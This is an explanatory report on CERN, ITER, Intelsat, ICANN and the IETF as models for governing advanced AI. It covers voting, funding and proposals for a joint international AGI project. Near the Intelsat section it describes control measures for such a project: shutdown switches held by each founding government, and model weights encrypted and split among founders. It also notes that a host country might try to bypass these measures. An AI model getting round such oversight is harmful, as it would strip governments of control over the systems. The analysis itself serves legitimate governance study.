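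A new programme needs the votes of two thirds of all members, currently 17. The 17 countries that pay least contribute less than 23 per cent of the money, so under this rule alone they could commit the other eight to a project those eight did not want. Members guarded against this in 1991 with a rule for the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. According to Microsoft's case study, the committee's recommendations needed the support of countries that paid at least 55 per cent of contributions. Members later raised the threshold to 70 per cent. At 2026 shares, Germany together with Britain, France or Italy could block a recommendation under the higher threshold. This is a mild form of the weighted voting that Intelsat's investors used. Routine business needs less support, and the threshold for CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025*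 (2026) was 51 per cent.

A member that falls two years behind with its contributions can lose its vote, as at the IAEA. The Council can also expel a member that breaks its obligations, whereas the chemical weapons treaty does not allow its members to be expelled.

Governments also watch how much of their money comes back as contracts. CERN tracks this with a simple ratio:

Return coefficient = a country's share of contracts ÷ its share of contributions

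A country that pays 4 per cent of the budget and wins 2 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.5. If a company from a country with a coefficient of at least 1 makes the lowest bid, CERN offers the two lowest bidders from countries below 1 a chance to match it, provided their bids were within 20 per cent of it. This spreads the work more evenly, and CERN still pays the lowest price.

### How members approve a collider

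In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 members voted for the LHC, far more than a two-thirds majority. Germany and Britain held out, arguing that France and Switzerland, where the laboratory stands, gained most from its spending and should pay more. The two hosts agreed to make extra contributions, and the Council approved the collider that December. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who led CERN then and wrote Microsoft's case study, says major projects require unanimity. The convention requires less than that, but a project of this size cannot easily proceed without the largest contributors.

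CERN is now seeking approval for a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, the Future Circular Collider, which would be a ring about 91 kilometres around. Physicists called for a machine of this general kind in 2020 and published a feasibility study in March 2025. In May 2026 the Council named it the preferred option but did not approve construction. Managers must first find a workable funding plan, so that members can decide by 2028 (CERN, 2026). The collider would probably start operating in the late 2040s.

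The first phase would cost about 15 billion francs, according to Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain*. Member states' contributions would cover half. CERN hopes for 3 billion euros from the European Union, and private donors have pledged 860 million, which leaves a gap of about 4 billion francs. Germany supports the project in principle but objects to using the EU's long-term budget for it. In October 2026 CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was touring European capitals to ask for support, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026).

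Residents also have a say. More than 2,400 people took part in a French public debate on CERN's future collider, and 80 local politicians from France and Switzerland called for more time and openness. The French debate commission was due to publish its assessment on 3 December, and CERN must respond to it, according to Lyon Capitale's *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN*.

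### Who runs the experiments

CERN's director-general runs the accelerators through an ordinary hierarchy of departments and managers, but the experiments work differently. CERN employs about 3,400 staff and fellows, while more than 13,000 physicists from around the world use its machines, and most of them work for universities and national institutes.

Visiting scientists at CERN form collaborations. ATLAS, one of the two largest, has about 3,000 scientific authors from around 40 countries. Each member institute has a vote on the board that elects the collaboration's leader, called the "spokesperson". The spokesperson cannot dismiss a professor in Tokyo or Manchester, and so relies heavily on persuasion and on the institutes' wish to have their names on the results. The institutes promise parts and labour in memoranda that are not legally binding, and they built much of the detector at home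 before shipping it to Geneva.

CERN also gains from having more than one collaboration. ATLAS and its rival, CMS, use different detectors, and each found the Higgs boson in its own data. Physicists had sought the particle for decades, and the two collaborations announced their results on the same day in July 2012. A new AI laboratory could likewise have separate teams test the same model without seeing each other's results.

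### Russia after 2022

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, but its institutes had helped build the LHC and its detectors. In March 2022 the Council condemned the invasion of Ukraine, suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new cooperation. It let the existing agreement run until it expired on 30 November 2024, which gave the experiments time to replace Russian staff and equipment. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost access, but Russians employed elsewhere could stay.

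The collaborations found it harder to agree on what to do. Some members refused to sign papers alongside Russian institutes, so for about a year the LHC experiments posted new papers without author lists. They eventually listed the Russian scientists without naming their institutes. The Council kept a separate agreement with an international laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, despite Ukrainian objections.

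Ukraine is an associate member. In 2022 the Council cancelled half of Ukraine's contribution for the year, and the full members covered the missing 500,000 francs in proportion to their usual shares, according to a CERN resolution.

### ITER: paying in parts

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, depends much more on equipment from its members. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its founding agreement in 2006. The EU bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. The members provide roughly nine tenths of this as finished parts, because each government wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor.

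As a result, the machine's most important components come from several countries. Europe and South Korea split the work of making the nine sections of the steel chamber that will hold the fuel, and Europe and Japan split the work of making the giant magnets around it. Each supplier had to set up its own production line. The edges of the first chamber sections differed from the design by more than the welding machines could handle, and repairs took years.

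Members originally expected ITER to cost about 5 billion euros to build and to start in 2016, a date they later moved to 2019 and then to 2025. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting research in 2034, running on full fusion fuel from 2039, and spending another 5 billion euros. Common estimates of the total cost exceed 20 billion euros, but the US Department of Energy once put it as high as 65 billion dollars, a figure ITER disputed. Nobody knows the true cost, because members do not have to disclose what their parts cost.

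Payment in parts was only one cause of ITER's problems. ITER is the first machine of its kind, and reviewers also criticised its management. CERN's detectors show that contributions in kind can work when the people making the parts have designed the machine together. At ITER, national agencies controlled most of the money, so the central team had little power over the agencies' suppliers. Contributions in kind also make it harder to exclude a partner. Russia has remained a full member of ITER since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the project received a large Russian magnet in 2023.

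### Four meanings of "a CERN for AI"

Some people who call for a CERN for AI want shared computing for academics. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, began campaigning in 2018 for a central facility that universities could use. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a small version, a pilot called RAISE, with 107 million euros to give scientists computing power, data and training. RAISE is a network rather than a laboratory.

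Others want a European competitor to the American companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan in 2025 for a laboratory that would build trustworthy advanced models and cost 30 to 35 billion euros in its first three years. That February the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also invoked CERN when she announced a 20-billion-euro fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing programme to let it support the gigafactories. These would give companies and researchers computing power but would not have a common research programme like CERN's.

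One version of a CERN for AI is a joint safety laboratory, which Ho and colleagues call the AI Safety Project. It would bring leading researchers together and give them enough computing power and access to models to study how to make AI safe.

The most ambitious version is a single international project to develop the most advanced AI systems. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one called MAGIC, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop such systems. Belfield suggests a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It would begin with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

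CERN's own plan is more modest. In October 2026 it agreed to build a model with the French company Mistral AI, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The model, trained on billions of simulated particle collisions, should help physicists identify particles and has little to do with governing AI. CERN and Mistral gave no budget or timetable.

### Costs, secrets and staff

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. That is about 2 billion dollars a day, more than CERN's members contribute in a year. The total includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI, but the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would still spend less than 2 per cent as much each year, so it would have to specialise or find a much cheaper method to compete. Belfield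 expected the largest training runs to require data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Only the single project would need to match that, since academic computing and safety research can be useful on far smaller budgets.

An AI laboratory could avoid ITER's mistake by buying chips with cash. But most of the money would go to American chip designers and their suppliers in Asia, and European governments would get few contracts for their own companies in return.

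CERN's rule that results be published would suit academic computing and most safety research. A safety laboratory would have to keep some findings private, however, such as new ways to defeat a model's safeguards, and companies would probably not lend it their models unless it promised to do so. The European competitor could publish its models' weights, which would help other researchers, but it could not then withdraw a dangerous model. A single project for the most capable systems would resemble a weapons laboratory more than CERN, because it would have to guard its weights from thieves and foreign spies, and its members' armed forces would want to use its systems.

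Recruitment is also easier for CERN. A physicist who wants to study the highest-energy collisions has to use the LHC, but an AI researcher can choose between several rich companies. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars. An academic facility could rely, as CERN does, on visitors paid by universities. The European competitor would struggle most, since it would need permanent engineers. A safety laboratory might draw staff away from the companies, as Ho and colleagues warn, though part-time secondments could reduce that risk. A single project could absorb whole company teams, but only if governments made the companies join.

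### A laboratory that never had to stop a rival

CERN has had competitors throughout its history. The Tevatron, an American collider near Chicago, searched for the Higgs boson until 2011. The United States also began building a collider more powerful than the LHC, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about 2 billion dollars. China has put off a decision on its own 100-kilometre collider until 2030, according to Swissinfo. CERN had no power over these projects and did not need it, because an American team finding the Higgs first would have disappointed European physicists but put nobody in danger.

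The same is true of shared academic computing. It is also largely true of a joint safety laboratory, whose discoveries would be useful even if companies carried on as before, although companies would still have to adopt its methods, which might slow their products down. A European competitor would add another developer to the race. Its supporters argue it could prove that safer models are commercially viable, but it would face pressure to release models as quickly as its rivals.

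The single project would fail to end the race if companies or governments could keep training equally capable systems elsewhere, and it would still have all the drawbacks of secrecy. The MAGIC proposal therefore pairs the project with a worldwide ban on training such systems elsewhere. Belfield would use access to advanced chips as the main incentive to take part. Either plan would need inspectors or export controls, which CERN has never had, and governments would have to agree on them before they could safely give up their own projects.

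## Intelsat: a satellite network owned by states and companies

Intelsat built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It gave more votes to members that invested more, whereas CERN gives each member one vote, whatever it pays. A government could take part directly or name a telephone company, public or private, to invest and vote on its behalf. Members paid to use the satellites and earned a return on their investment. Some people see Intelsat as a better model than CERN for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the most capable people at nearly all mental work, because they expect AGI's main uses to be commercial.

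### Why the leading country wanted partners

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but the United States launched the first communications satellite a year later and soon had a large lead in the technology. No other Western country could launch a satellite. The United States could therefore have built a network alone.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI, gives three main reasons why the United States chose to work with partners. President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race. His government also hoped to win influence in developing countries by connecting them before the Soviet Union could. And it expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build its own network, mainly for the profitable routes between rich countries. The United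 States needed some foreign cooperation in any case, because every international call by satellite requires a ground station at the other end.

Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half of its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Its mandate was to set up a global satellite system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable", in the words of its fifteenth-anniversary booklet (COMSAT 1978).

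European governments wanted access to the technology and a say in how the network ran. They considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the means, so they negotiated as a bloc. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The United States also kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote each and the Soviet Union to cause delays.

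### The interim agreements of 1964

The partners signed interim agreements on 20 August 1964. The signatures of eleven countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, took legal effect at that point, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

Members expected to spend 200 million dollars on the network. Each paid a fixed percentage, called its quota, and had the same percentage of the votes. The quotas below come from the British government's copy of the treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966).

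| Country | Quota and votes | Share of 200 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0% | 122.0 million |
| Britain | 8.4% | 16.8 million |
| France | 6.1% | 12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1% | 12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75% | 7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75% | 5.5 million |
| Japan | 2.0% | 4.0 million |
| Twelve others | 9.9% | 19.8 million |

Comsat could win an ordinary vote by itself. For 14 kinds of decision, such as the type of satellite, the budget and the charges to users, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so Comsat had to persuade at least one European member too. If a dispute over the first global system lasted more than 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 per cent, and Comsat could go ahead with the support of those three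 members even if all the Europeans objected. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

More countries could join, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total. The founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room, so Comsat's quota of 61 per cent could fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

Comsat also managed the network and chose the contractors, though the other members had to approve contracts above 500,000 dollars. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded satellite work without paying royalties, but the United States kept its rocket technology to itself because the same rockets could carry nuclear warheads. An AI project would find it harder to share useful technology while withholding dangerous technology, because the same model weights could help design a medicine or a weapon.

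Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. By 1969 its network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The other members accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The interim agreements committed all members to negotiating permanent terms, and the Europeans expected the American lead to have narrowed by then. The new terms were due to take effect by the start of 1970 but came three years late.

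### The permanent agreements of 1973

The permanent treaty, which appears in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect on 12 February 1973. In the Assembly of Parties, each government had one vote on long-term policy and treaty amendments. The companies and agencies that had invested met separately, also with one vote each. A Board of Governors, where votes depended on investment, decided on satellites, budgets and contracts. Small investors could form groups to share a seat on the Board.

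Each member's investment share now followed its use of the satellites:

Investment share (%) = the member's use ÷ all members' use × 100

Suppose, for example, that members use 10,000 telephone circuits in total, and one country uses 1,000 of them. If its use rises to 2,250 while everyone else's stays the same, its share rises from 10 per cent to 20 per cent (2,250 ÷ 11,250). Suppose also that the network is worth 500 million dollars, each circuit costs 10,000 dollars a year, and Intelsat needs 60 million dollars for new satellites.

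| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investment share | 10% | 20% |
| Value of its stake | 50 million dollars | 100 million dollars |
| Contribution to the new satellites | 6 million dollars | 12 million dollars |
| Yearly charges for use | 10 million dollars | 22.5 million dollars |
| Votes on the Board | 10% | 20% |

The country had to pay for its larger stake, but it also received a larger share of what Intelsat returned to its investors. Most domestic traffic did not count towards votes. If the extra circuits had carried only television programmes between the country's own cities, its costs would have risen just as much without increasing its voting power.

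No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, even if the member they represented had a larger investment share. For example, if a member had a 46 per cent share on a board of 21 governors, the other 20 would divide the extra six percentage points equally and gain 0.3 each.

The Board tried to reach unanimous decisions. If it couldn't, it could act with the support of at least four governors who held two thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors, however many votes they held. A member with 40 per cent of the votes could therefore block a proposal only if at least three other governors also refused to support it. Comsat had lost the veto it held under the interim agreements, and in 1979 it stopped managing the network.

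A member that wanted separate satellites for international public services had to consult the Assembly first. The Assembly then had six months to advise whether the new system would interfere with Intelsat's signals or cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but it could only make recommendations. The treaty did not apply to satellites used solely for national security.

Intelsat was stricter than the IAEA about late payments. An investor three months late with a capital contribution lost its rights automatically, whereas an IAEA member can owe two years' contributions before it loses its vote. Intelsat's Assembly could also expel a government that broke its obligations.

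### From near-monopoly to private company

More than 60 states had accepted the permanent treaty when it took effect, and about 100 were members by the end of 1980. China joined in 1977, after Taiwan's government withdrew. The American share of the votes fell from 61 per cent in 1964 to no more than 40 per cent under the new rules.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, where votes depended on each member's international use of the network. Most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so it would have had little influence. In 1971 it founded a rival network, Intersputnik, with eight allies, including Cuba and Mongolia. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* described it as an open international organisation, but it remained tiny compared with Intelsat.

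Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite services for more than a decade. The United States helped by banning launches of rival communications satellites from its territory in 1965. European countries gained their own rocket, Ariane, in 1979, and a regional satellite network, Eutelsat, began operating in 1982. American companies applied to compete with Intelsat the following year, and President Ronald Reagan gave permission in 1984. A fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic followed in 1988.

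Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, it had to cut them for poorer countries too, even though those countries had few other suppliers. Rich members had less reason to support an organisation that mainly benefited others, and after the Cold War the United States no longer needed it to win allies. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

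The United States helped undo the arrangement it had created, but its partners had also built competing networks, and the duty to consult did not prevent either. By then the original goal of connecting the world by satellite had largely been met, so losing the organisation did limited harm.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's 2025 study argues that the United States and a few allies could develop AGI under similar rules. The allies would gain access to the technology and some influence over its use. The United States would gain the allies' researchers and a more secure supply of chips, while keeping most of the control. The study also emphasises speed. Intelsat's founders signed their agreement only two years after Congress created Comsat, partly because there were few of them and they postponed the hardest questions.

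A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the idea into a detailed plan, which it presents as work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, would not be a founder, so that China might be more willing to join later.

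The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. As with Intelsat, these terms would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

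The project would hire one or more companies to build the models, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Other countries that also stopped would receive equity in the project and cheap, restricted access to its models. Countries that continued would lose all trade related to AI.

The plan would work only if American leaders believed that partners offered more than a national project would, and if the founders trusted one another with military secrets. Governments would also need power over companies that already exist. In the 1960s the US government had paid for much of the satellite research and controlled the rockets, so it could put a new company in charge. Today, however, private companies own almost all the chips used for AI.

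Those companies' spending also weakens the argument for sharing costs. The largest American technology companies are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year without a treaty, although Belfield, who proposes a similar partnership of allies, expected training runs to become too expensive for almost any company. Forethought answers that governments could pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would put the project far enough ahead to slow down when development became dangerous. It would also bring AGI closer, a drawback the 2026 note accepts in exchange for more control.

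### Why AI would be harder to share

Satellites posed no safety threat comparable to that of advanced AI. Under the interim agreements, members could not claim damages from one another if a satellite failed, because the worst result was lost money and interrupted calls. An accident with advanced AI could harm people in countries that had never used or invested in it. Intelsat's voting rule suited a service that mainly affected its users, but it would be a poor way to represent everyone exposed to a dangerous model. The 2026 note acknowledges that limiting the founders to a small group would be unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that this may be the only feasible choice.

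Competition from outside would also matter more. Intelsat could ignore Intersputnik because the Soviet network did not endanger users of the Western one. A rival AGI project in China could pressure the coalition to take risks, which would defeat one of its main purposes. According to Forethought's 2025 study, including China could reduce the danger of a race or a war, but a small group of allies would probably reach agreement more easily. The trade penalties in the 2026 note might discourage smaller countries, but China is much less likely to abandon its own AI industry in return for limited access to an American-led one.

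The United States could also abandon the agreement, with far worse consequences than in 1984. If it took sole control of the first AGI, its partners might have no chance to build a competitor. The 2026 note therefore suggests placing half of the computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country the means to shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

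These safeguards go much further than Intelsat's duty to consult, but engineers would have to make them work even if the country hosting half of the machines tried to bypass them. A model has to be decrypted before it can run, so dividing the weights protects stored copies better than copies in use. The shutdown switches would also create a risk, since one government could use them to halt a service that all the others had come to depend on.

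## ICANN and the IETF: running the internet without a treaty

Governments founded Intelsat by treaty, but the internet has no founding treaty and no owner. It consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, most of them private. These networks can work together only if each address is unique and equipment from different makers sends data in the same format. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the names and numbers, and engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write many of the technical standards. Both are multi-stakeholder organisations. Some global health funds also give companies and civil society groups seats on their boards, but governments provide most of the money for those funds.

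### One name, one address

When someone types "example.org" into a browser, a server at their internet provider queries a root server for the location of the directory of names ending in .org. The root servers all hold copies of the same master list of these directories. The .org directory points to the website's own name server, which supplies the site's numerical IP address. If two master lists differed, the same name could lead to different websites.

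ICANN decides which domain endings, such as .com, go on the master list. In April 2026 it began accepting applications for new ones for the first time since 2012. It also allocates blocks of IP addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators.

ICANN is a non-profit corporation under California law. The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) provide for three supporting organisations, which develop policy on IP addresses, country domains such as .fr, and generic domains such as .org. Advisory committees represent governments, individual users and technical experts. Of the 16 voting directors, a nominating committee chooses eight, the supporting organisations choose two each, and the users' committee chooses one. The president holds the remaining seat. Governments have no vote on the board, but the board needs a 60 per cent majority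 to reject advice from their committee that no government on it formally opposed.

ICANN expects an income of 165 million dollars in the year to June 2027 and plans for about 407 staff, according to its *Finance and Planning Update* (2026). The company that runs a domain ending, called a registry, typically pays ICANN 25.8 cents for each year of a registration. The registrar, which sells the name to the customer, pays another 20 cents. In the previous year's budget (ICANN, 2025), fees from these companies made up about 97 per cent of income. Country registries voluntarily contributed about 2 million dollars.

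ICANN enforces its rules through contracts with the same companies. A registrar that breaks its contract can lose its accreditation, and with it the right to sell generic names. In 2007 ICANN ended its contract with RegisterFly, an American registrar that had failed to renew customers' names. Another company took over about 850,000 names from RegisterFly. ICANN has much less power over country registries, most of which have no comparable contract.

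### The end of American oversight

Until 2016 ICANN managed the master list under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, whose officials checked every change. Other governments disliked this arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In 2014 the United States offered to give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place.

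ICANN's participants then had to work out who could overrule its board. One group spent a year on a plan to make the community ICANN's sole legal member, with the strong rights California law gives a corporation's members. The board objected and proposed its own plan. A participant quoted in The Register's *ICANN* (2015) accused the board of having "abused its role as a decision-maker". BTW Media's *ICANN's articles without members* describes the eventual compromise, in which the community appoints and removes directors but is not a member. The directors owe their duties to ICANN, not to the groups that nominated them. The American contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a judge refused four US states' request to block the change.

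The new body, called the Empowered Community, consists of the three supporting organisations and the committees for governments and individual users. ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* lists nine powers, which include rejecting ordinary changes to the bylaws, approving fundamental ones, and recalling the entire board. A decision needs at least three of the five groups in favour and no more than one against, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. Some decisions, such as recalling the whole board, need four in favour.

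The community can influence the board without a formal vote. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN to kill auction fund bylaws change*, reported that the board was about to drop an amendment that would have let ICANN switch off its accountability procedures in some circumstances. Directors had realised that the Empowered Community would not approve it.

### Rough consensus

The IETF has no members, so it cannot hold a meaningful vote. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and participants speak for themselves, not for their employers. The groups decide by "rough consensus", which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains with an example.

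Suppose a group has to choose between protocols X and Y. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with X, and why. One engineer objects that X is clumsier than Y and harder to program. The others agree, but reply that they already have a lot of code similar to X, and that an untested protocol might not work with existing equipment. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered the objection and has good reason to accept the drawback, the chair can declare rough consensus for X even if the engineer still disagrees. The engineer can appeal.

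One determined participant can block a decision in FATF or the Basel Committee, but not in the IETF. The IETF doesn't decide by majority either. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal to get a sense of the room, but five people who have found a serious flaw can hold up a proposal that a hundred others like. Resnick also rules out trading, in which two engineers each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because that would leave the group with two unsolved problems. The procedure depends heavily on the chair's judgement. Resnick wrote his guide partly because many groups had begun to treat humming as a vote.

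### Thirty years of IPv6

Nobody has to use an IETF standard. Companies generally do because their products otherwise could not communicate with everyone else's, but this incentive is weaker when an older standard still works.

The original system of internet addresses, IPv4, uses 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers could see that this would not be enough. In 1995 the IETF published a replacement, IPv6, with 128 digits and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses. The central stock of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. Yet by 2025 only about half of Google's users reached its services over IPv6.

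IPv4 and IPv6 cannot communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 must also keep paying to support IPv4 until nearly everyone else has switched. Many operators found it cheaper to make customers share IPv4 addresses, or to buy unused ones from other companies. Mobile operators in India and the United States adopted IPv6 sooner because they had to connect huge numbers of new phones.

Voluntary adoption let each network switch when it suited its business, without cutting off users of the old system. But it also meant the IETF could not set a deadline like the Montreal Protocol's for CFCs, or make companies pay for a change that mainly benefited others.

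### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke three Russian domain endings, including .ru, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that this would limit propaganda. He also said he would ask the regional registry for Europe to withdraw Russian members' IP addresses.

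ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2022), refused Ukraine's request two days later. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, he replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative. The European registry took a similar position.

The refusal was probably right for an organisation whose main task is to keep one master list. If ICANN could remove a country during a war, other governments would have a strong reason to build their own lists, and the same domain name might then lead to different places. But this neutrality also means ICANN cannot punish a state for anything it does elsewhere. Some registrars restricted Russian customers anyway. Murphy (2022) reported in *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains* that 36 internet policy specialists, including current and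 former ICANN directors, supported a separate list of sanctioned domains and IP addresses that networks could block.

### The blocked sale of .org

Many charities use .org addresses. Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, belongs to the Internet Society, which also helps to fund the IETF. In November 2019 the Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (Murphy, 2020) gives the price as 1.13 billion dollars. ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices earlier that year, and charities feared that a profit-making owner would charge them more.

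ICANN at first said it had no authority to act, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*. But the registry's contracts required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that approval. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to reject the sale and threatened to take "whatever action necessary". ICANN's board refused consent two weeks later.

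In ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the board reasoned that the registry would have had to repay a $360 million loan that did not benefit .org users, and would have lost the public duties that came with its non-profit status. Ethos complained that the decision set a dangerous precedent.

A single contract clause let ICANN stop a billion-dollar sale without any new law. It is unclear whether the board would have blocked it without the attorney general's threat. ICANN was no longer under federal oversight, but as a California corporation it still had to answer to an American official whom other countries had no say in choosing.

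### The UN review of 2025

Russia, China and some other governments have long wanted states to have more control over the internet, preferably through the United Nations. A UN summit in 2005 left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss policy but make no binding decisions. Governments agreed to review the arrangement after twenty years.

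Some proposals made before the review would have taken the management of internet addresses away from ICANN, according to an AFP report published by SpaceDaily. ICANN's head, Kurtis Lindqvist, said that the vast majority of governments the organisation had met believed the existing model worked, including some that had once been sceptical. Even so, delegates disputed draft after draft until the president of the General Assembly stepped in, according to Afnic, which runs the .fr domain.

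The Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 17 December 2025. The text made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, and ICANN kept its role. The RCC, which represents communications authorities from former Soviet states, nevertheless interprets the text as support for consolidating a multilateral, government-led approach. The next high-level review is due in 2035, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

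### How much power large companies have

ICANN's critics argue that it is too close to the companies it regulates, which provide nearly all its income and help write its policies. Registrars also vote on the fees they pay. CircleID's *ICANN Is Broken* objects to the board's decision to suspend a review of ICANN's accountability and warns that ICANN could become "a glorified trade association".

In May 2026 the board approved a temporary pause in several kinds of review. According to CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures*, the pause gives a community group time to redesign a system whose reviews overlapped, overburdened participants and led to recommendations that ICANN was slow to carry out. Those are reasonable grounds for reform, but they do not address the complaint about company influence, which outsiders have fewer ways to investigate during the pause.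 The community keeps its formal powers. When the board adopted its latest budget, any individual could petition one of the five groups to reject it, as NRO's *Notice to the ASO Community on Approval Action Community Forum* (2026) explains.

Large companies also have an advantage in the IETF, since they can pay engineers to spend years on a standard. Defenders of the IETF reply that rough consensus does not depend on how many people support a proposal, so a company cannot win by sending a hundred employees to hum for it. They add that competitors can ignore a standard that serves only one firm.

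Google's QUIC protocol, which speeds up web connections, shows both sides of the argument. Google tested it for years between its own browser and its own servers, which few other companies could have done. Engineers from many firms then made substantial changes to it, including to its encryption, before the IETF published it in 2021.

### Protocols for AI agents

*International AI Institutions* cites the lawyer Jacob Turner, who considers ICANN a model for governing AI. The comparison works best for AI agents, which need common ways to find one another, prove whom they represent and exchange tasks. Anthropic released a protocol for connecting models to tools and data in 2024, and Google released one for communication between agents in 2025. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

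Governments are also working on standards for AI agents. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on identity for people and AI agents in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The agency's security standards group increased its projects on agents from eight to 25 in a year. Of the 42 government delegations at its June meeting, 29 came from World Bank client countries, so poorer countries have formal representation that an open mailing list does not guarantee. But if governments and companies develop incompatible standards, agents may be unable to work across them.

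Technical standards can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it must keep. Biometric Update points out that they cannot determine who has to comply, who checks, or what happens to offenders. Two invented examples show why this limit matters more for some rules than for others. The numbers in them are one developer's gains.

| Rule | Developer's choice | Rival follows the rule | Rival ignores it |
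|---|---|---|---|
| Use a shared protocol | Follow | 3 | 0 |
| | Ignore | 1 | 1 |
| Do not build a dangerous model | Follow | 3 | 0 |
| | Ignore | 5 | 1 |

With the shared protocol, each developer does best by matching its rival. Once both have adopted it, neither wants to leave, but when neither has adopted it, neither wants to go first. IPv6 faced a similar obstacle. With the limit on dangerous models, each developer does better by ignoring the limit whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Open discussion may help them choose a protocol, but it does not remove the extra profit from breaking the limit. A penalty of more than 2 would make following the limit the better choice whatever the rival does, but someone would have to detect violations and impose the penalty.

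The IETF already faces this problem on a small scale. Since 2025 one of its working groups has been drafting a standard way for websites to state whether AI developers may use their content. Developers that ignore these statements get more data than those that respect them, and the IETF cannot punish developers for ignoring them.

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer proposes enforcing rules on AI developers by copying ICANN's control of a bottleneck. Most customers reach powerful models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. A new organisation of states, companies, researchers and civil society would license these APIs and revoke the licences of developers that broke its rules. Licensed APIs could have their own internet address ending, .aiapi.

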